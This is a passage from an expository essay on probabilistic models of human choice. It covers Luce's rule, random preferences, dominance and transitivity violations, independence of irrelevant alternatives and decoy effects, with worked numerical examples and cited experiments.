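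In a fourth model, the random-preference model, people make no errors. Their tastes vary from one occasion to the next, and they always choose the option they like best at the time. *Choice, preference, and utility* (2016), a handbook chapter, divides probabilistic models of choice into those with fixed preferences and noisy responses and those with varying preferences and error-free responses.

Gumbel noise can also represent changing taste, but it gives each option a separate draw. The random-preference model draws a single taste, and the person judges both options by it. For example, someone in a cautious mood values every risky gamble less. If one gamble is better than another under every taste a person could have, the model implies that nobody ever chooses the worse one.

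### What repeated gambles show

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee seem to have been the first to measure such a curve for gambles, at Harvard in 1948 and 1949. In the experiment reported in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), they offered a person a bet with a given chance of winning one amount and otherwise losing another. They repeated the offer several times and recorded how often the person accepted. According to *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964), the design relies on a postulate, named after the psychophysicist Fechner, that a person picks the option with the higher expected utility more than half the time and is indifferent when they pick each option half the time.

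Acceptance rose gradually as the prize went up, instead of jumping from never to always. *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, a history of the experiment, reports that Mosteller and Nogee took their results as support for both expected utility theory and the idea that utility can be measured.

A gradual rise in acceptance as the prize grows is evidence against a constant error rate, which would produce one fixed acceptance rate below the point of indifference and another above it. But it doesn't favour Luce's rule over the random-preference model. If a person's caution varies, they accept a small prize only when they are at their boldest and a larger one most of the time, so acceptance also rises gradually under that model. The rise doesn't show that the curve is logistic either, because the experimenter varies the prize in cents and the logistic curve is a function of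 value. Converting cents to value requires a theory of how much people value money, which has to be inferred from the same choices.

Later experimenters tested whether expected utility was the right theory of the values, and found that the answer depended on the noise. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked each participant 100 questions about pairs of gambles on each of two occasions. This gave them up to 200 answers per person, enough to fit each person separately. They added noise to the difference in value, as Luce's rule does, and compared expected utility with several more flexible theories, which they penalised for their extra parameters. For many participants, they could not show that several of these theories did better than expected utility.

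Repeating questions also helps estimate how often people err. In experiments that ask about the same gambles twice within a short time, 15% to 30% of answers commonly change. If a person errs independently with probability e each time, the chance of a change is 2 × e × (1 − e), so these switching rates correspond to error rates of about 8% to 18%. These error rates are averages over hard and easy pairs, so they can't show on their own whether errors become rarer as the gap in value between the options grows.

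Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, used a constant error rate instead, on 23 data sets with several thousand choices. They analyzed patterns of answers across questions. Suppose two questions each offer a safe gamble and a risky one. Suppose also that expected utility allows a person to prefer the safe gamble in both or the risky gamble in both, but not to mix. With a constant error rate of 20%, a person who prefers safety gives the pattern safe–safe 64% of the time, safe–risky 16%, risky–safe 16% and risky–risky 4%. A person who prefers risk also gives each mixed pattern 16% of the time. The two mixed patterns should therefore be equally common, whatever the proportions of the two kinds of people. If one is much more common than the other, that is evidence against expected utility.

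A difference between the two mixed patterns is evidence against expected utility only if the error rate is constant. Suppose instead that errors follow Luce's rule, and that everyone prefers the safe gamble in both questions, by a utility difference of 3 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Then 36% of people answer safe–risky and only 3% answer risky–safe. The first pattern is twelve times as common as the second, even though everyone's preferences are consistent with expected utility.

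When an experimenter scales down the chances of winning, the gap in expected utility between the options shrinks too. For example, one choice might be between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, and a second between a 25% chance of the first prize and a 20% chance of the larger one. Under expected utility, the gap in the second choice is exactly a quarter of the gap in the first. A person who prefers the certain prize by 3 takes it 95% of the time, but takes the 25% chance only 68% of the time. Their preference for safety seems to weaken, though it hasn't changed. Noise of this kind can pull one person's choices towards an even split but can't push them past it, so it can't by itself explain why the same person would usually pick the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second.

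Camerer and Harless shortlisted the theories that gained the most fit for the least added complexity, including prospect theory, expected utility and plain expected value. Which theory did best depended heavily on whether both gambles in a pair had the same possible prizes. Expected utility fitted fairly well when they did and poorly when they didn't. Given how much a constant error rate can distort such a comparison, the ranking is less secure than it might seem from the number of data sets.

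### Gambles that are plainly worse

A cleaner way to tell the models apart is to offer people a gamble that no sensible taste would favour. Suppose someone who cares only about average winnings picks $11 for certain over a 50% chance of $20 about 73% of the time. The average winnings differ by one dollar. They also differ by one dollar between a 55% chance of $20 and a 50% chance of $20, so Luce's rule implies that this person will pick the 50% chance about 27% of the time, which few people would do. Economists say that the 55% gamble *dominates* the other because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount, and a better chance of reaching some amount.

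In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) compared three models using an experiment where participants answered every question twice: Camerer and Harless's constant error rate, Hey and Orme's noise in the value gap, and random preferences. The constant error rate generally did poorly. Noise in the value gap predicted more choices of dominated gambles than participants made. Random preferences predicted none, but participants did make a few.

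The value-gap model fails because it assumes that only the gap matters. People seem to find a one-dollar difference easy to see when the prizes are identical and hard to see when they have to weigh a larger prize against a smaller chance. A probit curve wouldn't fix this, since logistic and bell-curve noise are almost the same at small gaps, and dominated gambles can be worse by as little as the experimenter likes. The few violations of dominance could be slips, in which case the random-preference model needs only a small added error rate.

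That repair works as long as the dominance is easy to see. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, found a pair of gambles in which most people choose the dominated one:

| | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better gamble | 2% chance of $6 | 3% chance of $8 | 95% chance of $99 |
| Worse gamble | 5% chance of $6 | 3% chance of $91 | 92% chance of $99 |

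The first gamble is better because it is the second with some prizes raised. Three of the second gamble's 5 percentage points at $6 pay $8 instead, and its 3 points at $91 pay $99. But a person who glances at the table sees two poor prizes and one good one in the first row, and one poor prize and two good ones in the second.

None of the models above can produce a majority for the worse gamble. Symmetrical noise around the true values can raise the share of people choosing it to at most half, and random preferences keep that share at zero. The majority also rules out the possibility that confused participants were simply choosing at random, which earlier experiments had left open because they found frequent violations but not clearly above half. People are misjudging the gambles in the same direction, which no value of β can describe.

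The two results are compatible. Together they suggest that how often people make mistakes depends on how the options are laid out and how easy they are to compare, so a β estimated from one kind of pair may be very inaccurate for another.

### Choices that go round in a circle

Under Luce's rule, odds multiply along a chain of choices, so someone who picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must pick A over C 88% of the time. Few people would expect that figure to hold exactly, so psychologists usually test weaker versions. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires the rate of choosing A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates, which is 73% here. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires only that A beat C at least half the time.

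Wilcox (2007), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, describes strong transitivity as the defining property of all models in which the chance of a choice rises with the difference in value and the amount of noise is the same for every pair. A violation therefore counts against the probit model as much as against Luce's logistic rule.

The dominated gambles already suggest how strong transitivity could fail. Let A be a 55% chance of $20, B a 50% chance of $20 and C a certain $10. Someone who cares about average winnings picks A over B nearly always, say 99% of the time, because the comparison is easy. They are indifferent between B and C. Strong transitivity then requires them to pick A over C at least 99% of the time. But this is an ordinary choice between a gamble and a sure thing whose average winnings differ by $1, and a person who gets such choices right 73% of the time violates the condition.

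Violations of weak transitivity would be a more serious problem for the rule, since no assignment of values could then predict even which option in each pair is chosen more often. The psychologist Amos Tversky looked for such violations in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles that ran from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00, with the prize falling by 25 cents and the chance rising by 1 in 24 at each step. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Eight participants, selected from 18 because they seemed prone to the effect, chose from each pair 20 times. Most of them tended to take the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance when the gambles were far apart, so their majority choices formed a cycle.

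For about forty years, people cited this as evidence that preferences themselves can be circular. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober disputed that in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), using the random-preference model. Suppose a person has three moods, each a third of the time, and ranks the options A, B, C in the first, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third. They choose A over B in two of the three moods, and the same is true of B over C and C over A. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though the person's preferences are transitive at every moment.

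There is a limit to how far such a mixture can go. Whenever a person prefers A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. The chance that they hold both of the first two preferences at once is at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1, so

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

In the example, both sides equal one third. A circle in which each option beat the next 73% of the time would break the limit, because A would have to beat C at least 46% of the time but would do so only 27% of the time. Regenwetter and his co-authors applied conditions of this kind to Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They concluded that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

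This reanalysis defends transitivity but not Luce's rule. If a person's true choice probabilities are circular, the rule is wrong about that person, whether the cause is a circular preference or a mixture of moods. The cause does change the learner's problem, because a mixture means there are several sets of real preferences to discover, and a single list of values would describe the person badly in every mood. Tversky chose both the gambles and the participants to produce circular choices, so we can't tell from his results how often such choices occur outside experiments designed to provoke them.

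### When caution looks like risk-taking

Economists often use noisy choices to measure how averse a person is to risk. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, prove that adding Luce's noise to expected utility in the usual way produces a contradiction, because beyond a certain level of risk aversion, the model predicts that a more risk-averse person is more likely to take the risk.

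Their example is a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. The standard formula gives m dollars a value of

m^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

where r measures risk aversion, and the logarithm of m takes over at r = 1. At r = 0 the person cares only about average winnings, and larger r means more caution. The value of the gamble is its expected utility. A person without noise takes the gamble if r is below about 0.19 and the $5 otherwise. With Luce's noise and β = 1, the formula gives the following.

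| Risk aversion r | Value of gamble minus value of $5 | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87% |
| 0.5 | −1.12 | 25% |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22% |
| 1 | −1.20 | 23% |
| 2 | −0.70 | 33% |
| 5 | −0.22 | 44% |

The chance of gambling falls until r reaches 0.75 and then climbs back towards 50%. When r is 5, the formula gives $5 and $60 almost the same value, and $1 a value only a quarter of a unit lower. The noise still has a standard deviation of 1.28 units, which is much larger than these differences, so the person seems to choose nearly at random.

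Because the noise is the same for every pair, the chance of taking the gamble rises and falls with the difference in value. For a cautious enough person, that difference is negative. As r grows without limit, the values of all prizes above a dollar shrink towards zero, so the difference must rise back towards zero, and the chance of taking the gamble rises with it. This proof doesn't depend on the shape of the noise, so it also applies to the probit. It holds for every pair in which bolder people prefer one gamble and more cautious people prefer the other, and it also works for the other standard formula for risk aversion.

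In the example, r = 0.5 and r = 1.15 both imply a 25% chance of gambling, so a learner who relies on the model can't use that figure to tell a moderately cautious person from a much more cautious one. If somebody takes the gamble only 10% of the time, no r fits at β = 1, so the learner has to raise β and treats the person's extreme caution as unusual consistency. Larger prizes make this worse by moving the turning point down towards the level of r at which the person is indifferent.

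In a 2015 working version of the paper, Apesteguia and Ballester checked how much this matters in practice, using experimental data from 253 people. The model with noise in the value gap gave an average r of 0.66, while a random-preference model, in which r itself fluctuates, gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The same anomaly can in theory affect estimates of how impatient people are, but there the two models gave nearly identical results, 0.27 and 0.26.

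The theorem reflects how utility is scaled and shouldn't be read as a discovery about cautious people. Expected utility theory determines a person's utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, so it is meaningless to say that two people with different r have the same β without a common unit for both. The usual formula sets a unit incidentally, and in that unit the differences in utility between options are very small for cautious people.

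Random preferences avoid the problem because the choice depends only on which option has the higher value, not on how much higher it is. The person takes the gamble whenever their momentary r is below 0.19, and raising their typical r can only make them take it less often. Wilcox had noticed the anomaly earlier in a narrower class of gambles. His model, contextual utility, keeps the noise in the values but divides the difference in value between the options by the difference in value between the best and worst prizes in the pair. In the example, the advantage of the $5 over the gamble now rises steadily with r, as it should, from 0.08 at r = 0.5 to 0.29 at r = 1, 0.71 at r = 2 and 0.90 at r = 5.

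Wilcox re-estimated the models on Hey and Orme's data. Contextual utility explained the choices better than either the value-gap models or random preferences, and its advantage was largest in predicting choices he hadn't used for fitting. Apesteguia and Ballester object that contextual utility no longer solves the problem once gambles involve more than three possible prizes. It also amounts to using a different β for each range of prizes, which means giving up strong stochastic transitivity, though the results for dominated gambles suggest that this is not much of a loss.

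### How much do simple models capture?

The logistic curve is still a reasonable default. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Functional Menagerie*, Stott (2006) built 256 versions of prospect theory by combining different formulas for the value of money, the weighting of probabilities and the noise, and fitted them all to experimental data. The best version used the logistic curve. He also found that the parts interact, so a noise curve that does well with one formula for value may do badly with another. The result therefore supports the logistic curve only in combination with the other formulas in that version.

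The noise deserves at least as much attention as the values. Wilcox (2008) compared five noise models in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk* and concluded that, for predicting choices, picking the right one may matter far more than picking between expected utility and a leading rival. Most of the field's effort had gone into modeling the values. Bhatia, Loomes and Read (2021) classified more than 150 models of choice in *Establishing the laws of preferential choice behavior*, but left out those that only describe how noise works, including Luce's, because such models place no restriction on the values.

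Until recently, experiments were too small for researchers to search among so many combinations without fitting chance patterns in the data. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice, with roughly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks to predict how often people chose each gamble, but constrained each network to take the form of a psychological theory. For example, one network might be limited to expected utility, with any curve for the value of money, while another could also distort the probabilities.

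This makes it possible to test Luce's rule without assuming a particular formula for value. A network can assign each gamble any value that depends on that gamble alone, and the softmax then turns the two values into a probability. If this predicts choices as well as a network that sees both gambles together, the rule's restriction doesn't reduce accuracy. Peterson and colleagues found that networks free to consider both gambles together predicted better. Their data reproduced the main historical discoveries about risky choice, and the familiar theories captured much of the pattern but left room for improvement. They then proposed a more accurate model, in which the way people evaluate a gamble can depend on the other gamble. Choices involving dominated gambles also suggest this kind of dependence.

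Sampling error limits how much of the variation in observed choices a model can explain. Suppose that 15 people answer each question once, and that the true proportions choosing the first gamble vary between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With so few people, each observed proportion would typically be off by about 11 or 12 points. Even a model that predicted every true proportion exactly would explain only about 75% of the variation in the observed ones, so 65% would be quite a good result for a softmax model.

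Pooling people also hides the shape of the curve. If half the participants have β = 3 and the other half aren't paying attention (β = 0), the group picks the better option 73% of the time at a gap of 1, as would a single person with β = 1. At a gap of 6, that person would be wrong in only 1 choice in 400, while the group would still be wrong a quarter of the time. The pooled figures would therefore look like a nearly constant error rate, even though every participant follows Luce's rule. To tell the difference, the experimenter needs many answers from each person, as Hey and Orme had, including answers to some easy questions.

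## Does adding an option change the odds between the others?

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a new option takes choices from the existing options in proportion to how often each was chosen before, whatever the new option is. People's choices depart from this in two ways. A new option that closely resembles an existing one takes choices mainly from that option. Luce's rule can't account for this, but some random utility models can. A new option also sometimes makes an existing option more popular, which no random utility model allows.

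### A second recording of the same symphony

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the first problem in his 1960 review of Luce's book. In his example, a listener chooses between one recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. The listener picks Debussy over either Beethoven recording 60% of the time and has no preference between the conductors. The strengths must then be in the ratio 3 to 2 to 2, so Luce's rule gives Debussy a 3/7 chance, or 43%, when all three are available. The rule therefore predicts that adding a second recording of the same symphony makes the listener more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy.

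In the better-known version, a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. If the commuter doesn't care about colour, Luce's rule gives each of the three options a third. Much more plausibly, the train keeps its half and each bus gets a quarter, so the odds of the train against the red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1. With buses in ten colours, Luce's rule would leave the train with 9%.

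The same error affects a learner who infers values from choices. If the commuter takes the train 50% of the time and each bus 25%, a learner who assumes Luce's rule will conclude that the train is worth log(2)/β more than a bus (0.69 at β = 1), even though the commuter values them equally.

Adding copies of an option can even make the order of popularity misleading. Kohli and Jedidi describe a general form of Debreu's example, in which people choose A more often than B until somebody adds copies of A. If A starts with 60% of choices and B with 40%, and one copy takes half of A's share, each version of A has 30% and B looks like the favourite.

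Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1963), in *Probabilities of choices among very similar objects*, doubted that someone who usually prefers tea would take coffee more often just because a tray held two cups of coffee and one of tea. They tested this using wagers instead of drinks. Kohli and Jedidi list this study among five early experiments that demonstrated violations of the kind Debreu described.

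The options needn't be near-copies for this to happen. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) gives the example of an expensive, high-quality car and a cheap, low-quality one. Adding a second car much like the expensive one leads people to prefer the cheap one. Researchers call this the similarity effect.

Pooled data can produce the red-bus pattern even if every individual follows Luce's rule. Suppose half of all commuters love trains, with strengths of 99 for the train and 1 for each bus, and the other half love buses, with strengths of 1 for the train and 99 for each bus. With one bus, the train gets 50% of journeys. With two, it gets 49% and each bus gets about 25%. Each commuter's odds between the train and the first bus stay the same, but the second bus takes riders mainly from the first because the people likely to use it were already taking a bus. To show that a person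 violates IIA, an experimenter has to observe that same person choosing repeatedly from both menus.

### Two repairs

Tversky's repair, which he published in 1972, is elimination by aspects. It treats each option as a bundle of features, or aspects, and gives each aspect a weight. The person picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option remains. In a formula,

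P(A, M) = sum over A's aspects of (weight of the aspect / total weight) × P(A, options on M that have the aspect)

The sum and the total weight both leave out any aspect that every option on M has, because it can't eliminate anything.

Suppose that "train" has a weight of 10, "bus" has 9, and "red" and "blue" have 1 each. If only the train and the red bus are available, the weights are 10 and 9 + 1, so the commuter takes each half the time. If both buses are available, the total weight is 21. The commuter picks "train" with probability 10/21 and takes the train. They pick "bus" with probability 9/21, which eliminates the train and leaves an even choice between the colours. They pick "red" or "blue" with probability 1/21 each and take the bus of that colour. The train therefore gets 10/21, or 48%, and each bus gets 5.5/21, or 26%. If no two options shared an aspect, the first aspect picked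 would always decide the choice, and the model would reduce to Luce's rule.

Elimination by aspects also handles the easy pairwise comparisons that Luce's rule handles poorly. Suppose someone can't decide between a weekend in Paris and a weekend in Rome, and each has a weight of 10. If a free breakfast has a weight of 1, they always choose Paris with breakfast over Paris without it, because breakfast is the only aspect that differs. But they choose Paris with breakfast over Rome only 11/21, or 52%, of the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity in the same way as the choices involving dominated gambles.

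When Tversky tested the model, it gave the best predictions for choices between gambles and between college applicants judged on several criteria, according to Exploring Economics' *The quirks of human decisions*. A conventional rational model did better on a simple visual task with one measure, such as counting dots. That makes sense, since options that differ in only one respect have few separate features for a person to work through.

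Economists more often use nested logit, which groups similar options into nests and applies a version of Luce's rule twice, first to choose a nest and then to choose within it. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, describes how distinct the options in a nest are:

strength of a nest = (sum of strength^(1/λ) over its options)^λ

The chance of choosing a nest is its strength divided by the summed strengths of all the nests. Within the nest, an option's chance is proportional to its strength raised to the power 1/λ. When λ = 1, this reduces to Luce's rule. As λ approaches 0, the nest's strength approaches that of its best option.

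If the train and each of the two buses have a strength of 1 and the buses share a nest, the nest has a strength of 2^λ. At λ = 0.5 that is 1.41, so the probability of choosing the train is 1/2.41, or 41%.

| Model | Train | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Nested logit, λ = 0.5 | 41% | 29% | 29% |
| Nested logit, λ = 0.1 | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Elimination by aspects, weights as above | 48% | 26% | 26% |
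| The buses count as one option | 50% | 25% | 25% |

In the random utility version of nested logit, options in the same nest have Gumbel noise with a correlation of 1 − λ², or 0.75 at λ = 0.5. On days when the red bus appeals to the commuter, the blue one usually would too.

Both repairs require more from the learner. In nested logit, somebody has to choose the nests, and an express bus might belong with the other buses or with the express train. Elimination by aspects learns the groupings from the data, but with ten options it can need up to 1,022 weights, one for every combination of options that might share an aspect. Luce's rule needs only nine free parameters for the same ten options.

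### Why decoys are a bigger problem

Nested logit is a random utility model because it only changes how the noise is correlated. Tversky showed that elimination by aspects is also a random utility model. To see why, suppose each aspect has an alarm, as in the race that produced Luce's rule, and the person considers the aspects in the order their alarms ring. Before the person sees the menu, that order already determines how they would rank any set of options.

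All such models share a limitation. The draws don't depend on the menu, so whenever they make A the best of A, B and D, the same draws make A the best of A and B. The reverse isn't true, because D might have had the highest draw of all. So

P(A, {A, B, D}) ≤ P(A, {A, B})

Regularity is the condition that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. Adding the blue bus to a choice between the train and the red bus doesn't violate it, because the train's probability stays at one half and the red bus's falls.

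Luce's rule implies regularity because, under his axiom, A's probability on the larger menu equals its probability on the smaller one multiplied by a number no greater than 1. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) write in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* that neither IIA nor regularity implies the other, but they use "IIA" for a weaker condition than Luce's axiom, one they equate with strong stochastic transitivity.

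If regularity holds for each person, it also holds for the group, as long as the same people, or random samples of them, see both menus. A mixture of train lovers and bus lovers therefore can't produce a violation.

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported violations of Luce's rule in 1982. Their participants chose between two products in categories such as cars, restaurants and beers, with each product better than the other on one attribute. Two weeks later, 93 of them answered the same questions with a third product added. This decoy was worse in every respect than one of the original products, but not the other. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) reports that the product that was better than the decoy in every respect gained nine percentage points of share on average across the categories. Under Luce's rule, it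 should have lost share or, if nobody chose the decoy, kept the same share.

Researchers call this the attraction effect. The option that the decoy favours is the target, and its rival is the competitor. Douglas Wedell showed in 1991 that the effect also occurs with gambles, using pairs such as an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, which both pay about $10 on average. Adding a decoy with a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both probability and payoff, makes people more likely to choose the first gamble. A decoy with a 62% chance of $13 makes them more likely to choose the second.

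Wedell's participants picked the target both times in about 20% of cases, switching gambles when the decoy moved. They picked the competitor both times less often. Someone who tossed a coin between the two good gambles would do each 25% of the time, so the evidence for an effect is the difference between the two rates rather than the 20% alone. The difference disappeared when both good gambles dominated the decoy, so adding a bad option isn't enough to produce the effect.

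Trueblood and colleagues classify decoys by how they affect the attributes. The target here is the 83% chance of $12, whose weakness is its prize. A *range* decoy has a still smaller prize, which widens the range of prizes on the menu and makes the gap between $12 and $15 look less serious. A *frequency* decoy adds another option on the attribute where the target is strong, its chance of winning. The decoy with a 78% chance of $10 does some of both.

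A decoy can also shift people's choices even if it isn't worse than any other option. In 1989 Itamar Simonson found that products tend to gain share when a new option makes them the middle choice, a result known as the compromise effect. The effect was stronger when participants expected to justify their choices to others, and Simonson argued that people choose the option supported by the best reasons.

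In a later experiment by Simonson and Tversky, one group split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. A second group also saw an expensive camera, and 57% chose the mid-priced one while 22% chose the cheap one. The odds of choosing the mid-priced camera over the cheap one rose from even to about 2.6 to 1. A model that allows for similarity would predict a shift toward the cheap camera instead, because the expensive camera resembles the mid-priced one more.

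This is strong evidence against IIA but weak evidence against regularity, because with a little over a hundred people in each group, a rise from 50% to 57% is only about one standard error. Many compromise effects also count against IIA but not against regularity, because the middle option does better against its old rival while its share of all choices stays the same or falls.

### How well do the effects hold up?

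In 2014 two groups of marketing researchers challenged the attraction effect. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect fairly reliably when they described products by numbers in a table, but it mostly disappeared when they used pictures or let people experience the products. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn tried to produce the effect with many products and usually failed.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when participants notice that the target dominates the decoy and don't already have a firm preference between the two original options. Simonson similarly objected that many of the studies that failed to find the effect had not tested it properly. These replies are reasonable, but if people have to spot the dominance and also be nearly indifferent, the effect should be rare among choices that nobody has designed to produce it.

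Some experiments found the reverse. Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling reported in 2018 that a decoy in a visual task could make people choose the target less often, which they called the repulsion effect.

Whether such results violate regularity depends on how researchers measure them. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, examined experiments that use two menus, one with a decoy for A and one with a decoy for B. Researchers usually added up the choices from both menus and checked whether people picked the target more often than the competitor. This method can give the wrong answer when a decoy attracts many of the choices in one menu.

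In their example, a participant picks A 30 times and B 20 times when A is the target, then A 15 times and B 10 times when B is the target. The odds of A to B are 3 to 2 on both menus, so IIA holds exactly. But pooling the two menus gives the target 40 choices out of 75, or 53%, which looks like a small effect. Averaging the target's share on the first menu (60%) with its share on the second (40%) gives the correct answer of 50%.

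Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed five studies with the corrected measure. They found the attraction effect in four, the compromise effect in two and the similarity effect in only one. The last result is surprising because the similarity effect is the most intuitive of the three. However, the options in these studies were similar without being near-copies, so we can infer little from this result about red and blue buses.

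Testing regularity also requires measuring the target's share of all choices, because a target can gain on its competitor without gaining share overall. Under regularity, A's share when its decoy is on the menu can't exceed its share when only A and B are offered, and the same limit applies to B with B's decoy. A's and B's shares of the pair add up to 100%, so the target's share of all choices, averaged over the two decoy menus, can't exceed 50%.

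By that standard, the attraction effect remained in three of the four studies that Katsimpokis and colleagues tested. It was clearest in an experiment with consumer products, where the average was between 58% and 64%. In the fourth study, which asked people to find the largest of three rectangles, the range was 48% to 53%, so the violation disappeared. The repulsion effect in the first experiment by Spektor and his co-authors disappeared too. A decoy that people can't easily tell from the target may simply take choices from it, as the blue bus does from the red one, and regularity allows that.

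Molter, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, ran a careful test with gambles that paid real money. They adjusted the prizes for each of their 40 participants until the participant was roughly indifferent between gamble A, with about a 75% chance of winning, and gamble B, with about a 65% chance. They then added one of four decoys.

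| Third option | Target | Competitor | Third option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse than A | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Slightly worse than B | 53% | 45% | 2% |
| Makes A the middle option | 46% | 37% | 16% |
| Makes B the middle option | 32% | 31% | 37% |

Gamble A got 60% of choices when the decoy was slightly worse than A and 45% when it was slightly worse than B. In the two attraction rows, the target (the gamble slightly better than the decoy) averaged more than 56% of choices. This violates regularity, the rule that adding an option can't increase the share of an existing one. The compromise effect was weaker. The target got 53% of choices when choices of the third option were excluded, and the uncertainty range included 50%.

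People vary widely around these averages. In the attraction trials, 15 of the 40 participants didn't favour the target at all, while nine chose it over the competitor more than 70% of the time. Katsimpokis and colleagues also found that people prone to the attraction effect tend to show the compromise effect and less of the similarity effect. In one study of consumer products, the correlation between the compromise and similarity effects was −0.77. When people depart from IIA in opposite directions, their departures partly cancel out, so a group can look closer to Luce's rule than most of its members are.

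Decoys are harder to study outside the laboratory because researchers don't control which options people see. Wu and Cosguner (2020) examined sales at an online diamond retailer. Shops list each diamond's quality by standard grades, so one stone can be plainly worse than another and cost more. They estimated that buyers noticed such a pair in only about 11% to 25% of cases, but that when they did, the better stone sold roughly two to three times as fast. They had to infer from the sales whether buyers had noticed, so these estimates depend on their model. The results fit the replies to the failed replications, which argue that the decoy effect depends on whether people notice that one option dominates another.

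### Menus that carry information

Luce knew that a new option can give a person good reason to change his choice between the others. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), he and Howard Raiffa describe a man who walks into an unfamiliar restaurant. The waiter offers him salmon or a more expensive steak. He would order steak in a good restaurant, but he isn't sure about this one, so he asks for the salmon. The waiter then returns to say that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak, because a restaurant that serves them is probably good enough to cook steak well.

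His tastes haven't changed, but he has learned something about the steak from an option he will never order. We could preserve IIA by treating "steak in a doubtful restaurant" and "steak in a good restaurant" as different options, but if every change to the menu can turn the options into different ones, no choice could ever violate IIA.

Howes and colleagues argue that laboratory decoys work in a similar way. Suppose someone knows nothing about three options A, B and D except that B is better than D. The options have six possible orders from best to worst, all equally likely at first, and B is ahead of D in three of them: B–A–D, B–D–A and A–B–D. B is also ahead of A in two of those three. This raises the chance that B is better than A from 1/2 to 2/3, so the person should choose B. If they can see that A is also better than D, only A–B–D and B–A–D remain and the chance returns to 1/2. This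 matches Wedell's finding that a decoy has no effect when both good gambles dominate it.

People usually know more about the options than that, so Howes and colleagues also simulated a person who roughly estimates each gamble's average winnings and notes which gamble has the better chance of winning and which has the larger prize. These comparisons are much easier than multiplying chance by prize. A person who combines them with the rough estimates earns more than one who uses the estimates alone, and shows attraction, compromise and similarity effects. If the estimates had no noise, the decoys in Wedell's experiment would have no effect.

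This is a good argument that people needn't be foolish to show these effects, but it depends on how the options were chosen. The inference from D to B is sound if options turn up more or less at random. In an experiment, though, the experimenter has placed the decoy on purpose, and in a shop the seller may have done the same. The argument also depends on how closely better chances of winning go with smaller prizes. In the simulations, the attraction effect shrank rapidly once the correlation between chance and prize fell below −0.9, and it reversed when the two traded off perfectly.

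*Phantom* decoys, which are better than the target and which people can see but can't choose, provide a sharper test. If people learn from comparisons, seeing something better than the target should make the target less attractive. An experiment with gambles found that it did. But when Pettibone and Wedell used consumer products, the phantom made people choose the target more often in four of the five versions they tried first. In a second experiment with 262 people, they classed 79 as showing this positive effect and 27 as showing the negative effect that Howes and colleagues predict. The rest showed little effect either way.

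People could also produce these effects without drawing any inference. In Noguchi and Stewart's model (*Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, 2018), a person repeatedly compares two options on a single attribute, such as the prices of two cars, and adds one point to the winner's tally. Eye-tracking studies show that people compare similar options most often, so they often compare the target with the decoy, and the target gains points that the competitor doesn't. Experimenters have also found decoy effects in birds, bees and amoeba-like organisms, which suggests that simple comparison can be enough to produce them. These findings also make it unlikely that the wish to justify a choice is the whole explanation. Howes and colleagues reply that such a process may exist because comparisons lead to better choices.

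*Valuations of target items are drawn towards unavailable decoy items* (Izakson, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) gives separate evidence that people use surrounding items as information. Participants saw three products on each side of a screen for four seconds. One product on each side was then highlighted, and participants had 1.5 seconds to choose between those two. They were more likely to choose the better product if its neighbours had also been good, even though the neighbours were no longer available. In a second experiment, participants offered more money for a product with valuable neighbours.

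The effect on choices was clear only in the fastest two-fifths of responses. We would expect this if people start the running tally of the drift-diffusion model closer to the side with the better products, because the starting point matters less when a decision takes longer. But when Pettibone tested the usual kinds of decoy, giving people between two and eight seconds to look at a menu, the attraction and compromise effects were weakest under the most time pressure. Giving people more time may therefore remove one influence of the menu while strengthening another.

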